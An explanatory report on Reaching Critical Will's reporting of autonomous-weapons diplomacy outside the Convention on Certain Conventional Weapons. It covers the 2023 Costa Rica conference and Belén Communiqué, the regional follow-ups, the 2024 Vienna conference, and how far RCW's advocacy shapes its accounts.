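# Reaching Critical Will's reporting on autonomous weapons conferences outside the CCW, from Costa Rica to Vienna and New York

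## Who Reaching Critical Will is, and why talks on autonomous weapons spread beyond Geneva

Reaching Critical Will (RCW) is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist anti-war organisation that dates from 1915. It follows and reports on intergovernmental meetings on weapons, archives governments' statements, and campaigns for disarmament. Felicity Ruby founded RCW in 1999. Ray Acheson, who came as an intern in 2005 and was running the programme by 2007, gave this history in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023). RCW worked mainly on nuclear weapons in its early years and later took up the arms trade, small arms, explosive weapons and autonomous weapons.

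Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page, in a version from before March 2026, lists a staff of three: Acheson as director, Emma Bjertén as manager and Laura Varella as coordinator. Reaching Critical Will's *December 2025 E-News* (2025) lists thirteen meetings they covered that year. Only three dealt specifically with autonomous weapons or with the convention under which states discuss them.

### The weapons and the Geneva talks

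An autonomous weapon system (AWS) uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human input, though a person may launch it. A drone whose pilot picks each target from a screen is not an AWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an AWS therefore probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

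UN documents usually say "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). RCW objects to the word "lethal" because a rule about "lethal" systems might not cover weapons that destroy objects or injure people. Governments were still arguing over the definition at the start of 2026. According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair of the Geneva talks had just cut the text defining "lethal" and restored the verb "identify" beside "select and engage". Some observers feared that the extra verb would narrow the definition, since a weapon would have to do more before any rule applied to it.

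The subject reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned about autonomous weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. That year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, is a meeting of government delegations. In 2023 they gave it a mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group had to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in 2026, and preferably finish before the end of 2025. This chronology comes from Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025).

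The "instrument" in the mandate can be a treaty or a set of voluntary principles. The full wording, given in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, adds that the group works "without prejudging its nature". Delegations could therefore spend three years drafting clauses without having agreed to negotiate a treaty.

Moving the issue to the CCW also changed the discussion. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, argues in the same issue of the *AWS Diplomacy Report* that the CCW's parties concentrated on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Human rights law, which also governs how police may use such weapons, got much less attention.

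### One objection is enough

The CCW's parties decide by consensus. A UN legal opinion of 2005 defines consensus as "the absence of objection", so one state can block a decision that 127 others support. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda, saying its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The group lost two of its five days to the dispute and spent the other three in closed informal sessions.

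The Review Conference of November 2026 went much the same way. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the text through the last night. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody there seemed able to explain. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported the same result of two more years of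 talks and no commitment to binding rules. Unlike Løvold, it also quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement".

The CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members, so about a third of UN members, including many Caribbean states, are not parties to the CCW. These states may attend the GGE as observers, as charities and international organisations do, but they cannot take part in its decisions or object to them.

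The convention offers a way round the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty and includes WILPF, pointed to Article 8. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority (65 or more) agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. A majority can therefore start negotiations, but it's less clear that it could finish them over Russian or American objections, because the parties might well keep deciding by consensus.

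### The argument over leaving

In Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), published three months before the Costa Rica conference, Docherty had argued for taking the talks outside the CCW. She found four faults in the CCW: its parties share no common goal, any one of them can block the rest, they set no deadlines, and some of them try to silence outside groups. (Russia and India had interrupted a non-governmental speaker that July.) She added that consensus is less equal than it looks, because a small state that blocks a text risks alienating its allies, while a great power risks little.

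Her evidence was three earlier treaties, each of which followed a failure in a consensus forum.

After the CCW's first review conference ended in May 1996 with landmine rules well short of a ban, 75 states met in Ottawa that October. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return at the end of the following year to sign a ban, and 121 states signed in December 1997. Only governments that had committed in writing to a treaty could take full part in the final talks, while others could observe. Texts could pass by a two-thirds vote, but no vote was ever needed.

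Cluster munitions followed the same pattern. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to open negotiations, Norway announced a separate process on the last day, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The 2017 nuclear ban went through the UN General Assembly instead. There the voting rule did matter, because one state voted against the text and would have blocked it under consensus. Docherty conceded that the General Assembly route had a drawback, which was that campaigners and the ICRC had to stay outside while governments settled the final wording.

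The case against negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. China, Russia and the United States are outside both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties, and no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the nuclear ban. If the aim is to restrain the armed forces most likely to field autonomous weapons, a weaker treaty that their governments accept might do more than a stronger one that binds only other states.

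Docherty answered that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that never sign. She noted that more than half of the countries with cluster munition stockpiles took part in the Oslo talks, and that many of the 47 countries that still hold stocks outside the treaty are phasing them out. This is real evidence, but cluster munitions are an old weapon that many armies could spare, whereas the leading armies are racing to get autonomous weapons. The nuclear example helps her less. She counted the nuclear powers' absence from the talks as an advantage because nobody was left to oppose ambitious wording, but the resulting treaty binds none of the states that own the weapons.

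States that do join a treaty may still suspend it under pressure. In 2025, RCW signed a statement on Ukraine's "unlawful suspension" of the landmine treaty. Ukraine had joined the treaty, but Russia, which invaded Ukraine, never did.

Still, the objection looks weaker after November 2026 than it did in 2022. It depends on the idea that staying in the CCW will eventually bring the major powers into an agreement, but so far they have only attended the talks. An outside treaty would probably give clear rules to the states that want them and put slow, indirect pressure on the others.

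The campaigners kept using both forums. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) returned to the GGE to urge it to adopt the chair's draft, warning that anything less would undo 12 years of progress. A year earlier, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) wrote that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. It also thought states might be missing a chance to connect autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI.

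Governments had started meeting elsewhere long before that. RCW counts eight gatherings between February 2023 and September 2024. Four were regional. At the first, in Costa Rica, Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for a treaty. The others were in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Austria held a conference in Vienna that was open to all. The remaining three, in The Hague, the United States and Seoul, were part of initiatives on "responsible" military AI, which work through voluntary commitments. Meetings outside the CCW were therefore not all aimed at a treaty, and the United States hosted one even though it resisted binding rules in Geneva. The General Assembly also took up the subject, and in 2025 some governments complained that its consultations were a "parallel" process.

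### How Reaching Critical Will reports

RCW covers the Geneva talks in the *CCW Report*, a periodical that reached its fourteenth volume in 2026. In 2023 RCW also used it to cover the outside meetings, although they had no formal connection to the CCW. On 7 May 2024, a week after the Vienna conference, RCW launched a separate title, the *AWS Diplomacy Report*, which has appeared occasionally. In 2025 it appeared only in May, while the *CCW Report* appeared between February and September and again in November.

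That May issue came out five days before the New York consultations it was about, so it is a briefing for delegates, not a report on the meeting. It opens with an editorial by Varella, followed by Docherty's article on human rights and then recommendations to states from Stop Killer Robots. All three contributors want a treaty. The editorial places autonomous weapons in "a racist, colonial, patriarchal, and capitalist world" and ends by appealing to the example of Mr Spock.

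RCW also posts governments' statements, working papers and resolutions in an archive organized by meeting. Acheson told the Wilson Center's interviewer that officials use it because the UN's own site is less complete and harder to search. Acheson had also heard of outgoing diplomats sending their successors there to look up their own country's past positions.

Some of the reporting is just as dry. Acheson's account of an online consultation in January 2026 goes through the chair's draft box by box, lists the changes, and attributes objections only to "a few participants". Other issues mix the two styles. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, carefully describes the GGE's March session and ends by declaring that the world must not go on without a treaty.

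Acheson said in the interview that RCW is not "an unbiased neutral party" and that "all of our work that is analysis, is also advocacy". RCW has belonged to Stop Killer Robots since that campaign began. In its reporting, it both records events and campaigns, often in the same paragraph.

RCW's reporting is most reliable on dates, draft wording and who proposed what. Other people who were in the room can check these details, and RCW would soon lose its diplomatic readers if it got them wrong. Varella's March report is therefore good evidence that the United States wanted "good faith human judgement and care" in place of "human control". RCW's reports are also good evidence of how short the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 was. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, recorded that the organisers had cut the meeting from three days to one, and Reaching Critical Will's *E-News,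 November 2025* (2025) reported that delegates finished in 31 minutes.

The summaries need more careful reading. In March 2026 Varella wrote that "most states are ready to take the next step", because support for negotiating on the chair's draft had grown during the week from over 40 states to over 70. Seventy is a little more than half of the CCW's 128 parties, if all seventy are parties. "Most" is defensible, but it suggests a wider margin than the figures show.

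RCW also tells its readers little about why the other side disagrees. The May 2025 editorial names Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States as the states that have blocked negotiations. It describes their tactics in detail and attributes governments' interest in the weapons to "an arms race logic". Russia, India and the United States had argued in July 2022 that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, which Docherty reported only to reject. RCW can't describe meetings it doesn't attend, either. The GGE held informal evening sessions without civil society on two days of the March 2026 meeting, and governments did their decisive bargaining in private that November.

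### Money and staff

In December 2025, Acheson wrote to subscribers that "RCW is struggling". WILPF had cut its budget, Bjertén would leave as of March 2026, and the remaining staff needed donations to carry on.

They carried on. The *CCW Report* covered the GGE in March, and that month Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, March 2026* (2026) included a request for monthly donations. RCW produced at least nine issues of a newsletter during the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring. The ninth, Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026), included another appeal for money and a warning that a technical fault was keeping new material off the website. Acheson was still in charge in May, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026).

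It is less clear whether Bjertén still works there. In November 2026, eight months after the date RCW had given for her departure, WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* page still listed her as programme manager. The page also has placeholder Latin text where a description of a peace congress should be, so it seems more likely that the staff list is out of date than that she stayed. If so, Acheson and Varella are now the whole team.

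## The 2023 Costa Rica conference and the regional meetings that followed

Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. A local non-governmental organisation, the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), helped to organise it. The conference met in Belén, in Heredia province near the capital, San José, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Belén Communiqué is named after this location. Many accounts, including the calendar in Reaching Critical Will's *February 2023 E-News* (2023), place the conference in San José instead.

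Stop Killer Robots met in San José from 20 to 22 February, before the governments' conference at Belén. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, told campaigners at the closing session, "We cannot wait any longer," according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). The GGE was due to resume in Geneva on 6 March, so the governments at Belén had ten days to bring any agreement to the CCW.

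### Who came and what they argued

The fullest account of the conference is *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, written for Just Security by Bonnie Docherty and her Human Rights Watch colleague Mary Wareham. Nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean sent representatives. Thirteen countries from other regions observed: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Russia, the United States, Japan, the Philippines, New Zealand and Nigeria. Russia and the United States had both resisted treaty negotiations in Geneva, which the Latin American and Caribbean governments were now preparing to call for. Austria and the Philippines later hosted their own conferences.

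Most of the speeches on record take similar positions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC, both called for a binding treaty. Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, warned that unconstrained use of the weapons could mean losing control over the use of force. Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, focused on systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful human control. She was concerned about their use in policing and border control as well as on the battlefield.

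Peru's delegates came to promote urgent negotiation of a treaty, according to *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023), a report from the Peruvian state news agency Andina. The Philippine delegation acknowledged that artificial intelligence could solve many old problems before turning to its risks, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*.

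The doubters' views are harder to find out because Docherty and Wareham did not report what the Russian and American observers said, or whether they spoke at all. The conference's official subject was the "social and humanitarian impact" of the weapons, which left little room for arguments about their military benefits. Japan made such an argument in Geneva two weeks later, saying that machines could process data faster and so distinguish targets better. The governments that met in Belén already broadly agreed, and the conference was useful because it got them to put their agreement in writing.

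### A commitment with no venue and no date

The states opened the communiqué by warning that emerging technologies challenge international peace and security and raise new questions about the role of people in war. They called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", both to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to preserve accountability, so that courts can still hold individuals responsible for what a weapon does and other governments can hold the state responsible.

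The states cited international humanitarian law, human rights law, the UN Charter and the Martens Clause. The clause, a provision of humanitarian law dating from 1899, appeals to "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience, and lawyers turn to it when no specific treaty rule covers a case. The states also said that the international community should respond to the dangers by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". Docherty and Wareham read this as an admission that existing law has limits. Governments that oppose a treaty usually argue that existing humanitarian law is enough.

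The main commitment is to work together to "promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". The instrument would contain prohibitions and regulations on "autonomy in weapons systems" to ensure compliance with international law and ethical perspectives, and to prevent the weapons' social and humanitarian effects.

The states promised to promote negotiations, not to open them, and each government could decide how hard to push. The commitment is broad in scope, however, because it refers to "weapons systems" without the word "lethal", which avoids the loophole that RCW fears in the Geneva texts. Peru's announcement of its aims for the conference had still used the word.

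The commitment also leaves open which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. The Belén states endorsed only the general approach, which probably made the text easier to adopt. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC wanted to ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to require human control over the rest.

The communiqué sets no deadline for a treaty, although later in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president jointly asked governments to conclude one by 2026. It mentions both the CCW and "other multilateral fora" without choosing between them. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago said at the conference that they would welcome action in places such as the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

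Some campaigners took this for a decision to leave Geneva, and may have hoped for one, but the governments had kept open routes both inside and outside the CCW. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed "the decision to work in alternative forums". The *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) of the Future of Life Institute, an American group whose president, Max Tegmark, attended the conference, described it as part of an effort "gradually sidelining the UN forum in Geneva". *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reported that in November 2023 Costa Rica, speaking for the CCW parties among the signatories, told the CCW's annual meeting that a protocol within the CCW was one way to reach a treaty.

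The communiqué looks stronger beside two statements from the week before. On 16 February the United States proposed a political declaration on military AI, which its State Department described as "non-legally binding guidelines". The same day the Netherlands closed a summit in The Hague with a "call to action" that warned against adopting military AI too slowly as well as too hastily. By the Dutch government's count, 57 countries endorsed it. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the American commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN discussions. Neither statement proposed new law. The Belén states asked for more, but they were a smaller group, and few of them are likely to build such weapons soon.

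### Twenty-nine, thirty-three or thirty-six

Accounts of Belén differ on how many states backed the communiqué. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International wrote "more than 30". The Future of Life Institute gave the number as 33 on 1 March, and the ICRC's president gave the same number in an April speech, *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints* (Spoljaric 2023). Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, a press release from New Zealand campaigners, attributes the call to 33 states but names only 29 as participants.

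The list of names omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These four and the 29 listed countries are all the independent countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, so "33" means the whole region.

Costa Rica apparently counted this way too. In November it referred to 36 signatories of the Belén Communiqué "and/or" a similar text from the Ibero-American Summit, a meeting of the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America and Europe. Adding the summit's three European members (Andorra, Portugal and Spain) to 33 signatories of the communiqué gives 36. If only the 29 listed participants had endorsed the communiqué, adding those three states and Nicaragua, the only one of the four missing states in the Ibero-American group, would give 33.

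Twenty-nine states of the region are on record as attending, but the organisers counted 33 as supporters. It is unclear why they counted absent governments as endorsers. Those governments may have sent their agreement from home, or the conference may have adopted the text in the name of the region without a roll call. Late endorsements could explain part of the gap, but the figure of 33 was already circulating within a week.

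The difference hardly matters for the politics of a treaty, because by September Dominica, Grenada, and Saint Kitts and Nevis had called for a treaty through the Caribbean Community, and the Ibero-American text covered Nicaragua.

### What Reaching Critical Will published

RCW announced the conference in its February newsletter, in a three-sentence item that also covered the campaigners' meeting. Afterwards it published a website notice, *Work on autonomous weapon systems gets underway in 2023* (2023), and the year's first *CCW Report*, which came out on 27 February, three days after the conference ended.

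The notice describes the conference in one sentence, saying that it adopted a communiqué calling for "the commencement of negotiations" on a treaty. This is a fair summary, though slightly stronger than the states' promise to promote negotiations. The notice also gives the wrong start date for the GGE, 4 March, which was a Saturday. The *CCW Report* correctly gives 6 March.

According to the notice, the issue contained a report on an online GGE consultation, the Costa Rica communiqué in English and Spanish, and a press release about the conference from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition to which RCW's parent organisation belongs. Only the report was RCW's own. In *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, Varella (2023) described a session on 20 February under the GGE's Brazilian chair, Flávio Damico. She compared what Russia said about building bridges with its record of blocking compromise,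 and expressed surprise that the American delegation said nothing about its new political declaration. She did not mention the Costa Rica conference, so the issue contains no RCW reporting from Belén.

RCW may simply have been overstretched. Its manager, Allison Pytlak, left that month after more than six years at WILPF. The programme was also covering a week of Arms Trade Treaty meetings in Geneva, and had told subscribers it would not monitor UN cybersecurity talks in March.

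RCW published its own assessment on 14 March in *Taking on the War-Builders*, a long editorial on the GGE's March session. Acheson (2023) gave the Costa Rica conference one sentence near the end, saying that it had "demonstrated what is possible and what needs to be done", but did not say what the states had committed to or how a regional promise might become a treaty.

Richard Moyes (2023) of Article 36, a British advocacy group that also campaigns for a treaty, conceded in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* that the communiqué "doesn't set a specific roadmap". He still thought it was important because it made political work outside the CCW normal, brought in Caribbean states that are not in the CCW, and gave other regions a model to copy. He expected no breakthrough from the GGE in March and thought its stagnation would now contrast with "real political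 action".

Moyes wrote as a supporter, and his article is as warm about Belén as anything RCW published, but his testable claims have held up fairly well. Caribbean and West African governments did hold regional conferences and issue declarations, and the GGE did stagnate. The regional declarations lacked a roadmap, though, and have not yet produced treaty negotiations.

That November, RCW reported on Costa Rica's statement at the CCW's annual meeting. Varella and Acheson recorded the states' willingness to accept a CCW protocol, and argued in the same report that it was "past time" to move the issue to a more democratic forum. That was RCW's position, and the signatories had not adopted it, but someone who read only the report's opening could easily think that the Latin American states had given up on the CCW.

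### From Santo Domingo to Port of Spain

The first follow-up came within a month, on 25 March 2023, when the Ibero-American heads of state and government met in Santo Domingo. They issued SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), which explicitly echoes Belén. (SEGIB is the group's secretariat.) The leaders promised to promote the negotiation of a binding instrument but dropped the word "urgent". They also wanted the instrument to uphold human rights law, while the Belén commitment had specified only humanitarian law, and they referred to the responsibility of armed groups as well as states. An item on growing support for a treaty in Reaching Critical Will's *April 2023 E-News* (2023) opens with the date of the summit.

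In April, Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence organised a conference on autonomous weapons at the University of Luxembourg. Spoljaric repeated the ICRC's call for new binding limits in her speech there and commended Guillermet-Fernández for the Belén Communiqué. The conference was open to people outside government and was not a meeting of one region's states, so no bloc was there to issue a joint position. The ICRC had already counted it among the year's important initiatives in *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), but RCW left it off the list of eight meetings outside the CCW that it published in May 2025.

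The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) agency for crime and security held a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 5 and 6 September 2023, in partnership with Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. The resulting declaration (CARICOM, 2023) called for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. It added few supporters, if any, because all of CARICOM's independent members were already among the 33 states counted as supporting the Belén Communiqué.

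According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the Caribbean governments used the declaration to raise a danger particular to their region, that autonomous weapons could reach criminals and terrorist groups. For small states without large armies, gangs with such weapons are a more immediate worry than a war between great powers. The governments also began to spell out what a treaty should prohibit, including systems used against people, which the main commitment at Belén had left open.

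Barbados acknowledged that autonomous weapons could bring a significant military advantage before it set out its ethical and practical concerns, according to InDepthNews' *Caribbean Moving Against Killer Robots* (2023). Reaching Critical Will's *September 2023 E-News* (2023) described the declaration as "historic" in a headline.

By then the Americas had produced several texts. In *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech to the Port of Spain conference, the ICRC's director for the region also mentioned a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué from the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. These texts show that diplomats kept working on the subject after Belén, but they shouldn't be counted as separate waves of support, because many of the same governments backed each of them.

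### Manila, Freetown and the list of eight

The next two conferences took the regional model outside the Americas. The Philippines, which had attended the Belén conference as an observer, hosted the Manila Meeting on Indo-Pacific Perspectives on 13 and 14 December 2023. Its region was harder to unite because it includes India, Australia and South Korea, which RCW names among the states blocking negotiations, as well as China. Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) praises the "strong declarations" from regional meetings of Latin American and Caribbean, CARICOM and West African states, but does not mention Manila. This suggests that the Manila meeting produced discussion but no joint call for a treaty.

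Sierra Leone hosted the regional conference for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024, officially on the "peace and security aspect" of autonomous weapons. Sierra Leone and the African Group had both told the CCW in November 2023 that they supported negotiating a treaty, so the Freetown declaration mostly confirmed existing support. But it showed that a regional call for a treaty was possible outside Latin America and the Caribbean.

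The May 2025 list gives a name, place and date for the Manila and Freetown meetings. Varella introduced the list with the word "luckily", as evidence that discussion had spread beyond the CCW. It had, but the list does not separate the three meetings on "responsible" military AI from the rest. The American one, in March 2024, was the first plenary for a declaration that Varella had criticised in February 2023 for not recognising that some autonomous weapons should be banned. The list includes it alongside the Belén and Port of Spain meetings without comment, and omits the Luxembourg meeting, where the ICRC called for binding law.

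The links in the list also give some idea of how closely Reaching Critical Will (RCW) had followed each meeting. Those for Belén, Port of Spain, Manila and Freetown lead to pages run by the organisers or host governments. Only the link for the Vienna conference, which Austria opened eleven days after the Freetown meeting ended, leads to RCW's own site.

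## The 2024 Vienna conference

Austria held the largest of the meetings outside the CCW on 29 and 30 April 2024, in the Hofburg, Vienna's former imperial palace. The conference was titled "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". About 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 states, more than are party to the CCW. Russia, China and the United States all spoke.

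Alexander Kmentt, then the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, explained the reasons for the conference shortly beforehand. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), he wanted a broader discussion than the GGE's mandate allows, with more states and more of civil society taking part. He also wanted to discuss ethics, in particular what kind of control people must never hand over to machines.

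Austria, the host, supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 17 April all the parties in its parliament had backed a motion urging the government to keep working for one. After the conference, Austria described the treaty it wanted in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that target people in a way that violates human dignity. All other autonomous weapons would require meaningful human control. The operator would have to understand how the system functions and assess the place where it will operate. Depending on that assessment, the operator might also have to limit how long the system runs, the area it covers, how many times it can strike and the types of target. A commander might, for example, let a system run for one hour over a stretch of open sea, against warships only.

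Computer Weekly reported the Austrian position more simply, as a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. (It also turned the Belén Communiqué into the "Berlin Communique".)

### Who was on the panels

Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called the present "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bombs. Schallenberg meant that governments still had time, though not much, to agree on rules before autonomous weapons spread. The comparison is a better warning than precedent, because governments did not agree on any rules for nuclear weapons until after the United States had used them.

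Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* records the programme. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave a keynote, and two high-level panels followed. The speakers on one panel, about whether people were losing control, were Tallinn, the ICRC's president, the foreign ministers of Austria, Bangladesh and Costa Rica, and a Norwegian state secretary. The speakers on the other, about how to move forward, were Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone, and a senior Sri Lankan official. None of the six governments that RCW blames for blocking negotiations was represented on either panel.

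Twenty experts then spoke on four panels:

- emerging technologies and the future of conflict
- human control and accountability under the law
- human dignity and the ethics of algorithms
- the effect of these weapons on relations between people and technology

According to the ministry's announcement, copied in Sharing4Good's *2024 Vienna Conference Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the third panel was to cover the processing of people as data and bias in the data sets. The fourth was to cover the danger of an arms race, the danger of the weapons reaching terrorists, and lessons from civilian AI.

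An Austrian diplomat moderated each panel with a colleague from the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, the Philippines or Costa Rica, which had all hosted their own conferences since February 2023. The experts came mostly from universities, think tanks, international organisations and campaign groups. They included Richard Moyes, who argued that people must understand both the system they are using and the place where they use it, and that states should prohibit systems for which this is impossible. A few specialised in military strategy, but none of the twenty is listed as a serving officer or an arms manufacturer. People who would use or build the weapons were therefore poorly represented on the panels, although Austria counted industry among the participants.

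### The chair's summary

Kmentt ended the conference by reading out a chair's summary, the host's own account of a meeting. Delegations did not have to agree to anything in it, whereas the Belén states had adopted their communiqué.

Austria wrote in the summary that "human control must prevail in the use of force", and that letting machines choose targets and decide who lives or dies challenges the UN Charter. It warned that distance and dehumanisation could make it politically easier to use force, and that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict. It also reported a "strong convergence" on the prohibit-and-regulate approach, under which states would ban systems that they cannot use lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate the rest.

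Two campaign groups quote Austria's passage on targeting people slightly differently. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* has "the most pressing ethical issue", while Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* has "a most pressing ethical issue". The first wording would make targeting people the top ethical concern rather than one of several serious ones, which would help the case for a separate ban on weapons that target people.

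The summary also contains a commitment to work urgently "for an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". Article 36 explained that Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's "key points", but did not say how many did. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* attributed the commitment to "the group" straight after describing participants from more than 140 countries, so a reader could easily mistake it for a promise by all those governments to work for a treaty.

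Austria sent the chair's summary to the UN Secretary-General as a contribution to his report on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly had requested the report in December 2023 through resolution 78/241, which asked him to collect views on the subject. Austria had presented the resolution with a group of states from several regions, and in committee 164 states had voted for it and five against. These figures come from Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who helped to get the resolution adopted and moderated one of the Vienna panels, in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

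The United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) runs to 179 pages and summarises government submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions". The Secretary-General used it to repeat his call for a treaty by 2026. In Geneva, a GGE document (United Nations, 2024) cites the Vienna summary in a footnote, next to the Freetown communiqué.

### Counting the speakers

RCW's most useful work on Vienna is its archive of the statements that governments and civil society groups gave on the second afternoon, after the panels. The programme allowed two and a half hours for them, or less than two and a half minutes per speaker.

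Reaching Critical Will lists 56 state delegations that spoke, counting Palestine, and six civil society groups: Stop Killer Robots, Article 36, WILPF, Amnesty International, Encode Justice and Soka Gakkai. It marks three more entries as "not delivered": Viet Nam, a youth initiative on humanitarian law and the Greek party SYRIZA. The list gives each speaker's title as "Mr." or "Ms." Thirteen of the 56 state speakers were women, compared with four of the six from civil society. These figures cover only the people who read the statements out, who may not have written them or led the delegations.

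Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers can be used to check other accounts of the conference. The fullest press report, Michael Klare's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (2024), written for the American Arms Control Association, attributes the closing summary to Schallenberg. But Reaching Critical Will lists Kmentt as the only speaker in the closing session, which agrees with Bilgeri's account.

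Klare also named 12 states that supported negotiating a treaty, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan. Seven others preferred to keep the discussion in the CCW: Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. RCW's list of statements includes all of these states except Austria, whose minister spoke in the opening and on a panel.

Klare's broader claim, that "most of the states represented" wanted a treaty, is harder to support from what happened in Vienna. In total, 63 governments spoke, including the Holy See and those that spoke only in the opening or on the high-level panels. Not all of them asked for a treaty, and even if they had, they would have been fewer than half of the 144 states present.

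He may still have been right about what governments wanted. Costa Rica counted 33 Latin American and Caribbean states behind the Belén Communiqué. Only 12 of them are on the list of statements, and a thirteenth, Costa Rica itself, spoke on a panel. Giving no speech does not mean the other 20 had changed their minds. Article 36 counted over 110 states that had at some point spoken in favour of a binding instrument, which is better evidence for a majority than the speeches in Vienna.

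Of the six governments that RCW accuses of blocking negotiations, Russia, the United States, Australia and South Korea spoke. Israel and India are not on the archive's list of speakers, though they may have attended.

RCW's list is less clear about the capacity in which people spoke. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch addressed the conference as chair of the GGE, and the Dutch government published the speech. The list has only "Netherlands (Mr.)", which could refer to this speech or to a separate national statement.

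SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) found that states weigh many considerations in private but rarely raise them in multilateral debate, which can make it falsely seem that the only choice is between a treaty and no treaty. Sorting the 56 Vienna statements into those for and against a treaty would probably repeat that mistake.

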